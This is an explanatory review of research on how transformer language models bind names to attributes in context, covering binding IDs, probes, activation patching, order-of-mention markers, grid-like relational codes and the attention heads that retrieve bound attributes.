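# How language models bind names to entities and attributes in context

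## What binding is and how researchers look for it

Language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To answer questions about a text, a model has to keep track of which person or thing each fact is about. Researchers call this binding. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates it with two sentences, "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", followed by the question "Which city does Bob live in?"

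Swapping the two countries changes the right answer from Bangkok to Paris but leaves the list of words in the text the same, so a method that uses only that list can't get both versions right. Simple rules about word order are not much more reliable. Choosing the country nearest to the name "Bob" wrongly gives France, which is at the end of the previous sentence. Choosing the last country mentioned works for Bob but fails for Alice.

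An entity is a person or thing mentioned in the text, usually by name. An attribute is a property that the text gives to an entity, such as a home country, a job or (for a box) its contents. A relation connects the two. Here the relation is living somewhere, and Feng and Steinhardt write the facts as *lives(Alice, Paris)* and *lives(Bob, Bangkok)*. Binding is representing that an attribute belongs to a particular entity and not to another one in the same text. Mix-ups are possible only when the text contains two or more things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt therefore ask about every person in each of their test texts. A model that always answered "Bangkok" would be right about Bob, and only the question about Alice would show the mistake.

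Binding is easy to confuse with other things a reader does, such as resolving coreference, which means identifying which words refer to the same entity. If the text continues "She works as a nurse", the reader has to work out that "she" means Alice before binding the job to her.

Binding also differs from recalling stored facts, although the Alice and Bob example requires both. Neither sentence mentions Bangkok, but the model learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. It stores that fact in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed for every text. The model can't rely on its weights for where Bob lives, because the text may be new. Binding therefore has to happen in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. A model that answers "Paris" has probably bound Bob to the wrong country, while one that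 answers "Chiang Mai" has probably bound him correctly but got the capital wrong.

Entity tracking is needed when the text changes facts it gave earlier. If the text adds "Bob moves to Peru", a new binding has to replace the old one. Tracking requires binding, but a model could bind well in a text where nothing changes and still make mistakes after a few moves.

### The binding problem before language models

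Psychologists and neuroscientists studied binding before language model researchers did. If the brain codes colour and shape separately, it is unclear how a person looking at a red square and a blue circle avoids seeing a blue square and a red circle. Treisman (1996), in *The Binding Problem*, listed candidate mechanisms, including cells tuned to conjunctions of features, spatial attention, and synchronized firing across brain areas. In her earlier feature integration theory, as summarised in *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019), an object's features are unbound until a person attends to it, and can switch with those of other objects. Vision scientists still disagree about whether the binding problem exists. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, argues that it does, citing displays of moving dots in which people pair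 colour and direction wrongly at the edge of vision, following the pairing at the centre.

Artificial neural networks have the same problem. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple next to a green pear activates all four units, and so does a green apple next to a red pear. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace this ambiguity back to Rosenblatt in 1961. It later became a central issue in the debate over whether neural networks can handle symbols. Greff and colleagues considered it still unsolved. They argued that architecture and weights largely fix how information flows through ordinary networks, which leaves little room to combine it differently for each input.

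With language models, researchers have moved from asking whether networks bind to asking how they do it. Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark an entity and its attribute with a shared tag, called a binding ID. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to find out what makes such tags appear.

### What a transformer does with a text

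The language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (64 of them in the open model Qwen3-32B). At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}$$

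Here $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The MLP term comes from a small network that processes each position separately. Only the attention term brings in information from other positions. Since layers add to the stream, a late layer can still use what an early one added. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) relies on this throughout its analysis.

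Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head does the same kind of matching. From the vector at position $t$ it computes a query, $q_t = W_Q r_t$. From the vector at every position $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $k_s = W_K r_s$, and a value, $v_s = W_V r_s$. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and the head converts these scores into weights that sum to one:

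$$\alpha_{t\to s} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{s'\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The head then adds up the values in these proportions and, after one more matrix multiplication, writes the result into the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what arrives. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the match depends on what the vectors contain. So the same head can connect Bob with Thailand in one text and with Peru in the next, which is the kind of flexible routing that Greff and colleagues found missing in ordinary networks.

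The sum runs only over positions up to $t$, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. This restriction is needed because the model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the answer.

This restriction limits where a model can represent a binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the example "Tim loves tea", where no information about tea can reach the position of "Tim". Likewise, in the Alice and Bob text, the vector at "Bob" contains no information about Thailand. The token "Thailand" is the earliest place where the model can represent that the two belong together. The question comes after the story, so the model can't use it when processing the story. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why the model stores information at the story's tokens in a form that could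 help answer many questions.

### Probes: what information is present

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. To look for Bob's country, researchers could write a few thousand texts like the example with the countries shuffled, run the model on each, and save the residual stream at the last token of the question. They would then train a classifier on the saved vectors without changing the language model. The classifier is most often linear, of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the saved vector and the output is a probability for each country. If the probe predicts the right country far more often than chance on texts outside its training set, the vector contains that information in a form that a linear map can extract.

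Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used probes to examine wrong answers. Their prompts paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as interference, and then asked for the word paired with one of the nouns. They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, 14 of which made enough errors to analyse. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe on its residual stream still identified the right word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking at random among the eight action words.

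To test whether the probe had only picked up which words occurred, or which came last, the researchers held the eight pairs fixed and changed only the noun in the question. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe's answer followed the noun more often than chance would predict. So some wrong answers came from models whose internal state still carried the right binding. The effect varied widely between models and was close to zero in the weakest ones.

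Probes can also mislead because a powerful enough classifier may work out the answer itself from surface cues in the vector. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a standard check, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task and measure how much better it does on the real one. If it does equally well on both, the result is very little evidence about the model. This risk is one reason to prefer linear probes, which have less capacity to work out the answer themselves.

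### Activation patching: what information the model uses

Even if a probe is perfectly accurate, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Researchers test this directly with activation patching, also called interchange intervention. They run the model on one input, replace some of its internal vectors with those from a run on another input, let the rest of the computation proceed, and look at the output.

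Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the technique with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the partial sum at some location, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). Researchers then run it on (4, 5, 6), where the partial sum is 9, and save the vector at the suspected location. They run (1, 2, 3) again, replacing the original vector at that location with the saved one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

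The same paper describes a tiny network in which a probe succeeds and this test fails. The network has three hidden units. For an input $(i, j, k)$, the first holds $i+j$, the second $i+j+k$ and the third $k$. The output copies the second unit and ignores the others. A probe can read the partial sum $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output. When the inputs sum to 6, for example, setting the first unit to 9 leaves the output at 6.

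They designed that network to make the point, but trained networks also hold information that a probe can read and the model doesn't use. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters with different traits and found that the tokens describing one character also carry the previous character's trait. A probe can read this extra copy, but when asked which character has a certain trait, the model uses the tokens that describe that character and not the copy.

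A location can also affect the model's output even when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on transformers that count objects in images. At the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. A weak probe result is therefore a poor reason to rule out a location. At the final layer, probes read the count well, but patching had no effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which then need a causal test. That seems the right standard for claims about how a model binds.

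Prakash and colleagues used patching to study Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They gave it a story in which David fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. Bob isn't in the story, so the model answered "unknown", as its instructions required. They also ran a version with Bob in David's place. When they copied the residual stream vectors at Bob's name from that run into the first one, the answer changed to "beer". This shows that the answer depends on what those vectors carry. It is harder to tell exactly what they carry, because a residual stream vector holds many things at once and patching replaces them all.

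To get further, researchers write down a complete algorithm that the model might be following, say which internal vector corresponds to which of its variables, and make the same swap in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the output that the patched algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{patched model}(o_n, c_n) = \text{patched algorithm}(o_n, c_n)\,\right]$$

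Here $o_n$ is the original input, $c_n$ is the counterfactual input that supplies the replacement, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means the algorithm predicted the effect of every swap.

A swap that has no effect can still score above zero. In the tiny adding network, the swap never has any effect, but the prediction still comes true whenever the two inputs have the same partial sum, which happens in about 7% of pairs when the digits are drawn at random from 0 to 9. So the choice of pairs matters a good deal, and the most informative pairs are those where the algorithm predicts an answer that neither run gives by itself. In one experiment by Prakash and colleagues, the original answer was "coffee" and the counterfactual answer was "tea". After the swap, the model answered "beer", as their algorithm predicted. It is hard to see how carrying over the other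 run's answer could produce that.

Even so, a high score applies only to the kind of text tested, and a different algorithm that makes the same predictions would score equally well. Prakash and colleagues also ran their interventions on 80 stories per experiment, using only stories the model had answered correctly, so their scores cover only how the model reaches correct answers.

Ravulapalli and colleagues did intervene on errors, using a related method that adds to a vector instead of replacing it. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they shifted the residual stream away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average, while random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The intervention also made some correct answers wrong. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B it hardly helped. Even shifting towards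 the known correct answer fixed only 18% of that model's errors, so the vector that the probe reads has little effect on its output.

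## Binding IDs: vectors that mark which attribute belongs to which name

A model that has read about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand could track who is in which country in at least two ways. It could write the name "Bob" into the vector at "Thailand", since attention lets that position use information from names earlier in the text. Or it could give Bob and Thailand the same marker, and Alice and France a different one, without recording Bob's name at "Thailand". Feng and Steinhardt found that models mostly use shared markers, called binding IDs.

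The main test, CAPITALS, consists of texts like the Alice and Bob example, in which each name and country is a single token. Every prompt ends with the start of the answer, such as "Bob lives in the city of", and the model has to complete it with the right capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, which Meta released in 2023.

### The hypothesis and its two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt describe the mechanism in four steps:

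1. For each pair in the text, the model forms a marker that doesn't depend on which name or country is in the pair. With two pairs, we can number the markers 0 and 1.
2. At the name in pair $k$, the model stores the name together with marker $k$.
3. At the attribute in pair $k$, it stores the attribute together with marker $k$.
4. When a question mentions a name, the model retrieves the attribute with the same marker.

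They add that nothing else in those vectors affects the answer. This strong claim makes the hypothesis easy to test because, if it is true, researchers can move vectors between texts and predict exactly how the answers will change. The fourth step doesn't explain how attention finds the matching attribute. Later work explains this with a mechanism called a lookback.

One prediction is factorizability, meaning that each vector can be exchanged on its own. Suppose another text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Peru". Peru is in the first pair, so its vectors carry marker 0, just as France's do. If we paste Peru's vectors over France's, the model should now output that Alice lives in Lima. If the model had instead stored the person's name in the country's vectors, the pasted vectors would link Peru to Carol rather than to Alice.

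Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at every layer and froze the rest of the text so later tokens couldn't adjust to the change. For names, they also replaced the vectors at the following token, which carried binding information too. The results matched the prediction. When they replaced the country in the first pair, the answer about the first person changed to the new capital and the answer about the second person stayed the same. When they replaced both the name and the country, the model answered a question about the new name with the new capital. Asked about the old name, whose vectors were gone, it gave all the candidates roughly equal probability.

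The other prediction is position independence: if the marker decides the answer, it shouldn't matter where in the text the vectors sit. LLaMA models make this possible to test because they don't store position in the residual stream. Each attention head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between positions $m$ and $n$ is

$$q_m^\top k_n = (R_m W_Q x_m)^\top (R_n W_K x_n)$$

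where $R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations. Changing $R_n$ to $R_{n^*}$ makes the vector $x_n$ appear to be at position $n^*$ without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt used this to slide the two names past each other until they had traded places, and then did the same with the two countries. If position alone carried the binding, the trade would have given Alice Bob's city.

Almost nothing changed for the names. For the countries, whichever one moved later in the text became slightly more probable, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and not as part of binding. A plausible cause is that these rotations tend to weaken attention to distant tokens.

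They correct for the bias when they report accuracy. They subtract each attribute's median log probability over all the questions from its log probability on the current one, then pick the attribute in the text with the highest result. The correction doesn't use the right answers, so a correct result must still come from the model's vectors. But the accuracies below are based on the model's calibrated probabilities, and the answers a user would see could be wrong more often.

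Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any mechanism with both properties must be a binding ID mechanism. This follows from their definition, but the definition doesn't specify what the markers consist of.

### Adding and subtracting markers

The simplest possibility is that a marker is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the name or attribute:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

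Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the full representation of entity $e$ in pair $k$, $f_E(e)$ is the part that depends on the entity, and $b_E(k)$ is the marker. The second formula does the same for attributes. The markers for an entity and its attribute can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match when it answers.

Nobody can read $b_A(k)$ off directly. We could add the same vector to every marker and subtract it from every $f_A(a)$, and all the sums would stay the same. Differences between markers don't have this problem. To estimate one, Feng and Steinhardt took the vectors at the second country, subtracted the vectors at the first country of another text, and averaged over 500 samples:

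$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\left[Z_{A_1}(c) - Z_{A_0}(c')\right]$$

where $Z_{A_k}(c)$ stands for the vectors at attribute $k$ in text $c$. Since the countries are random, their own contributions average out.

In a toy model, each vector has three numbers. The first encodes the person (Alice is 1, Bob is 2), the second the country (France is 1, Thailand is 2), and the third the marker (5 for the first pair, 8 for the second). The marker difference is then (0, 0, 3). To swap the markers on the countries, we add this difference to France's vector and subtract it from Thailand's.

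| | Original | Country markers swapped | Both kinds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 8) |
| France | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 8) | (0, 1, 8) |
| Bob | (2, 0, 8) | (2, 0, 8) | (2, 0, 5) |
| Thailand | (0, 2, 8) | (0, 2, 5) | (0, 2, 5) |
| Where does Alice live? | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |

After the first swap, Alice's 5 matches the 5 on Thailand, so the model answers "Bangkok", although the vector for France still represents France. Swapping the markers on the names as well gives Alice the 8, which matches the 8 on France, so Alice is paired with France again.

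Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA-30b and measured accuracy against the original text. They repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length as the estimated differences.

| Accuracy by the original text | No change | Attribute markers swapped | Entity markers swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
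| First person, random vectors | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person, random vectors | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With only two candidate answers, a model that could no longer match people to cities would score about 0.5. A score near zero means that it almost always gave the other person's city. The double swap is even better evidence because it changes twice as many vectors as a single swap but restores the correct answers, which general damage to the vectors wouldn't do.

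The comparison with random vectors is a weaker check. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely affects a model's output, so most directions that carry any information would pass.

The model also uses the swapped bindings in further reasoning. In ONEHOP, a harder task, it must use added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" to work out which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. After a single swap, accuracy fell to between 24% and 28%, roughly what is left when the original scores are subtracted from 100%. After both swaps, it returned to 71% and 77%.

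Feng and Steinhardt got similar results with sentences that join three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". A single swap lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less, whichever term the question asked for. But each text kept one term constant (both people came from Italy, for example), so the model still had only two pairs to separate.

### How far apart two markers have to be

To find out which vectors can serve as markers, Feng and Steinhardt first subtracted the estimated difference between the two pairs' markers from the second pair, so that both pairs had the same marker and accuracy fell to chance. They then added new vectors to both pairs and checked whether accuracy recovered. The new vectors were combinations of the marker differences $\Delta(1)$ and $\Delta(2)$, which they had estimated from texts with three people. They ran this experiment on the smaller LLaMA-13b to save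 computation.

Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new markers were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations that don't lie between any of the original markers. So the markers work more like points in a continuous space than a fixed list of labels, and the model can tell two of them apart if they are far enough from each other. This suggests that a text with many entities could crowd that space, although the model never had to separate more than two pairs in this experiment.

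### Other tasks and other models

If markers don't depend on content, the ones from a text about coloured shapes should also work in a text about people and countries. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on CAPITALS texts with three people. They removed the differences between the markers, as before, and added the differences from another task.

| Source of the marker differences | What its texts look like | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
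|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | One person and one country per sentence | 0.88 |
| PARALLEL | Both names first, then both countries | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| BIOS | People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| Chance | | 0.33 |

The PARALLEL result helps test whether the markers are just labels for sentences. They could be in the other tasks, where each name always shares a sentence with its country. PARALLEL puts all the names and countries in one sentence, and its markers work almost as well as those from CAPITALS itself. BIOS does much worse, probably because its attributes are whole sentences, while the method changes the vectors of a single token. Even the 0.71 from SHAPES is well below 0.88, so the markers are only partly the same from task to task.

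Swaps also worked more reliably in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt tested models from the LLaMA family and from Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes, and found binding IDs in every sufficiently large one. They take this as a counterexample to the common view that larger models are harder to interpret. However, the comparison only covers models with up to 30 billion parameters, and all the models date from 2023.

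Li and Webb found that much smaller networks can develop such markers too. They trained a transformer with about 90 million parameters on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of words, paired differently each time. With varied training data, swapping the markers switched the answer 100% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when each token in training served only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

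A plain network without attention also reached 100%, so the mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer's design. But every sequence had the same five slots, so a network could use the slot itself as the marker, which a model reading ordinary text can't do.

### Direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which the model does record the partner itself. They listed the answer options of a multiple-choice question before the question:

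> C: Negative
> A: Positive

A film review followed, and the model had to answer with the letter for its sentiment. LLaMA-30b couldn't do this, so the researchers used Tulu-13b, a LLaMA model further trained to follow instructions.

They then took a second prompt with the letters swapped and copied vectors from it into the first. Copying only the vectors for the last piece of each option word and the space after it switched the answers almost completely. Under the binding ID hypothesis, this should have changed nothing, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and its vectors should hold the same word and the same marker in each. The copied vectors must therefore contain the letter as well as the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

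It isn't clear why Tulu uses direct binding here while the model tested on CAPITALS uses markers, since in both tasks one item comes before the other and attention could carry information from the first to the second. The tasks differ in format, but so do the models, and Tulu's additional training may have contributed.

### Order of mention as the marker

The numbers 0 and 1 in the hypothesis are only names for two markers. The markers could be arbitrary, like two colours, or they could record which pair came first. The swap experiment can't settle this, because the average difference between the second country and the first includes anything that distinguishes a second mention from a first one. In all the tasks in the table, the first entity also goes with the first attribute and the second with the second.

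Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for order directly. Their texts list the contents (attributes) of seven boxes (entities), such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with "Box Z contains the". They ran 1,000 such texts through Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, and saved the vector at the box's letter in the final phrase.

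Dai and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, most clearly in layer 8, the boxes fell along the first of these directions in the order they were mentioned. They call this information the ordering ID. They found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues moved the vector for Box Z along it in equal steps. Without any change, the model answered "coffee". After one step it answered "stone", the second item in the list, and after two steps "map", the third. Further steps gave "map" again, then "string", "watch" and "meat", so the model repeated one item and skipped another ("coat"). Their explanation is that each place in the order covers a stretch of the line, so a fixed step can land in the same stretch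 or jump over one. This fits the finding that nearby markers are hard to tell apart.

The pattern also held on average across six kinds of text, including ones about people selling or moving things. For example, the item three places further down the list got its largest boost after about three steps.

At first sight this conflicts with position independence. But Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent position of a vector that the model had already computed. If the vector contains the information "second one mentioned", moving it somewhere else doesn't alter that information. Order of mention is also different from token position: Bob is the second person in the text whether his name is the tenth token or the fortieth. Dai and colleagues separated the two in three ways:

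- They put filler such as "I will find out that" before the text, which moves every box to a later position. The value along the ordering direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler and a high correlation with order.
- They repeated a stock sentence about one box, so that boxes with different places in the order appeared at the same token position. The vectors still lined up by order.
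- They inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") after the first pair. One step along the direction still led to the second item, although an interjection now stood where that item's box had been.

Order of mention is also distinct from binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to remove any statement of what was in which box, for example "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The order values of objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before, so the model tracks the order of objects and boxes even when nothing connects them. This is enough for retrieval when the text mentions boxes and their contents in matching order.

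This approach is harder to apply when a text puts several objects in one box. A 2025 follow-up with the same title, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, scattered three objects for one box through the list. Reading out the order of all the box's objects then required more than 20 directions, so a single line was not enough.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the vectors only in the final phrase, not in the description of the boxes, where Feng and Steinhardt had found their markers. The claim that the vectors and markers hold the same information is therefore an inference from how the answers change. Dai and colleagues also report that the steps had about twice as much effect in Float-7B, a fine-tuned model that does better on this task, and suggest that this might partly explain its advantage. But they scaled the intervention by a factor of 5 in that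 model instead of 3, so the comparison is not very informative.

Feng and Steinhardt had speculated that some attention heads compare binding IDs, because an attention score is a product of two vectors and could measure how close two markers are. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found evidence for this in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Their prompts list nine objects in boxes and ask where one of them is. For each head, they multiplied the query at the last token with the keys at the boxes, and compared the box whose place in the order matched that of the object with the boxes whose place didn't:

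$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{order matches}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{order differs}\right]$$

Usually only two or three directions accounted for the difference. Swapping the right box's key with another box's key along those directions moved part of the head's attention to the wrong box. Also swapping them along nine or ten directions that encode the object's identity moved most of the attention, while swapping along random directions had almost no effect. So heads compare order but don't rely on it alone.

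*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on order as a common finding about language models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order becomes less dependable in the middle of long lists.

### A grid for entities and relations

A single order marker per person isn't enough when the text gives several facts about each person. Suppose Brad was born in Paris and lives in Houston. If Brad, Paris and Houston all carried the same marker and nothing else, the model couldn't tell which city he was born in and which he lives in.

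Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the model gives each attribute two indices, one for its entity and one for its relation. Houston would have the indices [1, 2], for the first person and the second relation, and Austin [2, 1]. They tested this in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, open models from 2024 and 2025. Each text describes three entities with four relations each, or twelve attributes in all. They used 1,000 texts in each of five domains, such as cities, jobs and products. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the texts as short stories to make them less repetitive.

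Dai and colleagues took the layer 15 vector at every attribute and used partial least squares regression to fit a linear map from these vectors to the two indices. This method finds directions in the vectors that vary together with the indices, whereas principal component analysis uses only the variation in the vectors. Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When the researchers plotted the attributes along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

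The fit was almost as good when Dai and colleagues replaced the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 with other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9, 27. They conclude that the model encodes order and not exact numbers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if four groups of points spread out in three or more directions, a linear map can send them to almost any four numbers, rising or not. A test with an out-of-order sequence, such as 1, 4, 2, 3, would have been more informative.

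#### Moving attributes around the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues asked it questions that show a relation by example. After a story in which Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the prompt reads "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The question doesn't name the relation, so the model can't answer by finding the same words in the story.

They sampled 10,000 points across the plane of the two strongest directions. In 50 texts, they moved each attribute's vector towards each of these points and recorded how strongly the model then predicted that attribute. Labelling each point with the attribute that scored highest there divides the plane into cells. Each cell belongs to one combination of entity and relation, and an attribute's score is highest near the centre of its cell and falls towards the edges.

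In some domains, cells were missing from the map, and the scores of neighbouring attributes overlapped there. This suggests that two directions are too few to separate all twelve attributes, and that the grid simplifies a structure with more dimensions.

As a control, the researchers pushed the attribute vectors either along the grid's directions or along random ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the push along the grid grew, while random pushes had little or no effect. This control has the same weakness as the random vectors in the CAPITALS experiment. Shifting one index at a time gave more specific evidence. When the researchers shifted the relation index in the example part of the question from one relation to the next, the original answer became less likely and the answer for the next relation became more likely. Shifting the entity index had the corresponding effect. However, these results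 are average changes in the model's scores and don't measure how often the answer changed.

#### Order, meaning and other kinds of text

A relation seems to keep the index from its first mention, even if it comes later in the description of the next person. To rule out that the index is simply an attribute's place in the list of facts about a person, Dai and colleagues kept the order of facts for the first entity and shuffled it for the other two. A map they fitted on the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts well, and a map fitted on the original texts did the same for the shuffled ones, with $R^2$ around 0.8 (1 would be a perfect prediction).

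They also tested whether the grid reflects what the relations mean. In one set of texts, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, so the first two relations are similar and so are the last two. In other sets, the first three or the last three relations are similar. When projected onto the grid's directions, attributes with similar relations had similar vectors, and the groups changed between sets to match the relations. The pattern was much less clear under a random projection.

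If the grid encoded only order, the groups would have been the same in all three sets, so it seems to encode some meaning too. But similar relations were always next to each other, and in the sample texts a word such as "but" or "yet" separates the two groups, so the model might be responding partly to that break. Texts in which the first and third relations are similar would better distinguish these explanations.

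A map that Dai and colleagues fitted in one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. Predictions improved when they first added a vector that shifts the activations from one domain to the other, and they conclude that the grid has the same structure in each domain but sits in a different place. However, they computed a separate shift for every cell, so choosing the right shift requires already knowing the indices. In some cases the shift alone predicted the indices better than the unshifted activations did. These problems make it hard to say how much structure the domains share. The transfer from SHAPES to CAPITALS is better evidence of a shared code, because Feng and Steinhardt's marker differences contain nothing about the particular countries or people in the target text.

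Dai and colleagues also used their method to read bindings out of a model. On short template sentences, it did better than an earlier tool called propositional probes. They then tried it on real documents from a collection researchers use to test fact extraction. Its predictions were better for documents that resembled the training documents than for others.

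## How a question finds the bound attribute

Markers keep each attribute attached to the right name, but to answer a question the model must still retrieve the attribute. When a prompt ends with "Box F contains the", the vector at the final "the" needs information about one of several objects mentioned earlier, and only attention can bring it there. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that do this in LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. In their 2025 paper on lookbacks, Prakash and colleagues described this kind of retrieval as an algorithm and tested it in a model ten times as large.

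### Four groups of heads

The prompts in the 2024 experiments list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and end with an unfinished sentence about one of them, "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't succeed by finding an earlier copy of the same phrase and continuing it. LLaMA-7B gave the right object in 66% of 500 prompts, compared with 14% for a random choice among the seven.

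To find the heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a vector for every later component that reads it, whereas path patching replaces only what one component sends to another. The replacements came from prompts with random boxes and objects. The score of a path was the relative change in the probability of the right object:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

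They started with the heads that had the largest direct effect on the output, then looked for the heads that feed those, and so on backwards. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1% to performance, they had 72, counting a head again for each extra token position where it works. This is what the heads do when the question is about Box F:

| Group | Heads | Token where they act | What they mainly attend to | What they pass on |
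|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "F" in the list | The words about Box F | Unclear |
| Position detectors | 20 | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | The apple's position |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Final "the" | "F" in the question | The apple's position |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Final "the" | "apple" | The word "apple" |

The output of the position transmitters changes the queries of the value fetchers, which determine which tokens those heads attend to. The transmitters don't pass on the word "apple", which moves only once, directly from its own token to the end of the prompt.

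The evidence for this comes from copying the outputs of attention heads between prompts. Suppose the original prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C.

- If a head carries the object, copying its output from a question about Box B should make the model answer "cup".
- If it carries the box label, copying from a question about "Box Y" should give "pot".
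- If it carries the position, copying from a question about Box C should give "cross", the third object in the original list.

All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried its position. The structure readers didn't respond clearly to any of the three tests, so their name is based only on what they attend to. They also matter least, since the full model still got 58% right without them.

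"Position" could mean the token's number in the text or the object's rank in the list. To find out which, Prakash and colleagues altered the prompt they copied from. With filler at the start of the list, or between an object and its box, the copied position still led to the predicted object in 35% to 38% of cases. The rate fell to 25% with an extra pair at the start, 16% when a box was named before its object, and 18% when the prompt said that an object "is not in" the box. They speculate that the model counts the pairs from the start of the text and also tracks how each sentence relates object to box. That would fit the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found, although even the highest of these success rates is low.

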